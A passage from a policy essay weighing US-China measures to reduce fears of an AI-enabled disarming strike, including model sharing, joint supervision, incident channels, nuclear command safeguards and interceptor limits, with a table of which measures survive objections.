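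The biggest concession would be to give rivals the most advanced AI or a role in overseeing it. If Chinese inspectors worked inside American data centres, the United States would find it harder to surprise China with a new capability. In a modest precedent from the Cold War, American scientists gave the Soviet Union information about technology that prevents unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. That made Soviet weapons safer without giving away an American military advantage.

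Recent practice suggests that Washington would not share its best AI. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access to the model so they could repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. They also report that it included no Chinese institutions when it began, and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. By July, the American government was restricting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved US users. The industry analyst Paul Triolo called Chinese access "politically radioactive", even for defence.

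Joint supervision would also leave China with doubts, because inspectors can watch a data centre but cannot easily prove that nobody is running a copy of the model elsewhere. American officials would worry about theft. Dodge and Hochberg point to the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1953. It spread peaceful nuclear technology and trained personnel, some of which ended up in weapons programmes.

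The Center for American Progress argues that two governments could slow the most advanced AI without trusting each other, as long as each thought it was in its own interest. A shared fear of losing control of AI might persuade them to start. But each would still need to know whether the other had slowed down, because a secret project could put the one that held back at a serious disadvantage.

MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a smaller exchange in which technical experts compare ways of testing models and preventing cyberattacks, misuse for weapons and dangerous errors. The talks would not cover export controls or access to American models. This would be useful for safety, but China would learn little from it about how American forces plan to use AI.

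### Which measures survive the objections?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat on any limits. In their view, American companies would follow the rules because courts would enforce them, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies broke them. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. These cases are good reasons to insist on verification, but much weaker evidence that no agreement can help, especially when a government would want to do its part whatever the other side did. For example, the United States loses nothing by keeping humans in charge of its own nuclear weapons if China secretly does not.

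They also call it a "category error" to treat AI like weapons that inspectors can count. The same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. This is a serious problem for limits that depend on tracking software. It applies less to chips, and their plan depends on keeping chips and chipmaking tools from China, though they admit that some get through current controls. Perry World House adds that companies already publish some of their standards and testing practices, which makes these easier to cite in an agreement than a classified programme. The centre began a project in November 2026 to identify measures that China, the United States and the other nuclear powers might accept.

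The last objection is that the leading country would give up a real advantage. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key supplies could last five to ten years, and they want to use that time to stay ahead. Sharing the best models would give up much of this lead. Incident channels and more careful language would do little to reassure China because they would leave the lead intact.

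| Measure | Would it ease fear of a disarming strike? | Main obstacle | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful statements | Slightly | Rivals may see a change of tactics | Yes |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very little | No agreed definition | Yes, as protection against accidents |
| Incident channel | Very little | China may not answer in time | Yes, for slower incidents |
| Accepting mutual vulnerability | Considerably, if believed | Damage limitation | Only if American policy changes |
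| Leaving nuclear command systems alone | Partly | Hidden violations | Partly, if each side also secures its own systems |
| Limits on tracking | Considerably | Nobody can count better software | Mostly not, except perhaps for sensors near a rival's coast |
| Limits on interceptors | Partly | Damage limitation and North Korea | Yes on verification, but not under current policy |
| Sharing or joint supervision | Considerably | Loss of the lead, theft and hidden copies | Only for safety methods |

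Of the options in the table, interceptor limits best combine reassurance with verification. The two governments could most easily ban orbital interceptors before either had deployed them. The Pentagon plans to begin flight tests of parts for such interceptors in 2027, and each successful test would give the programme more supporters and make a ban harder to negotiate.
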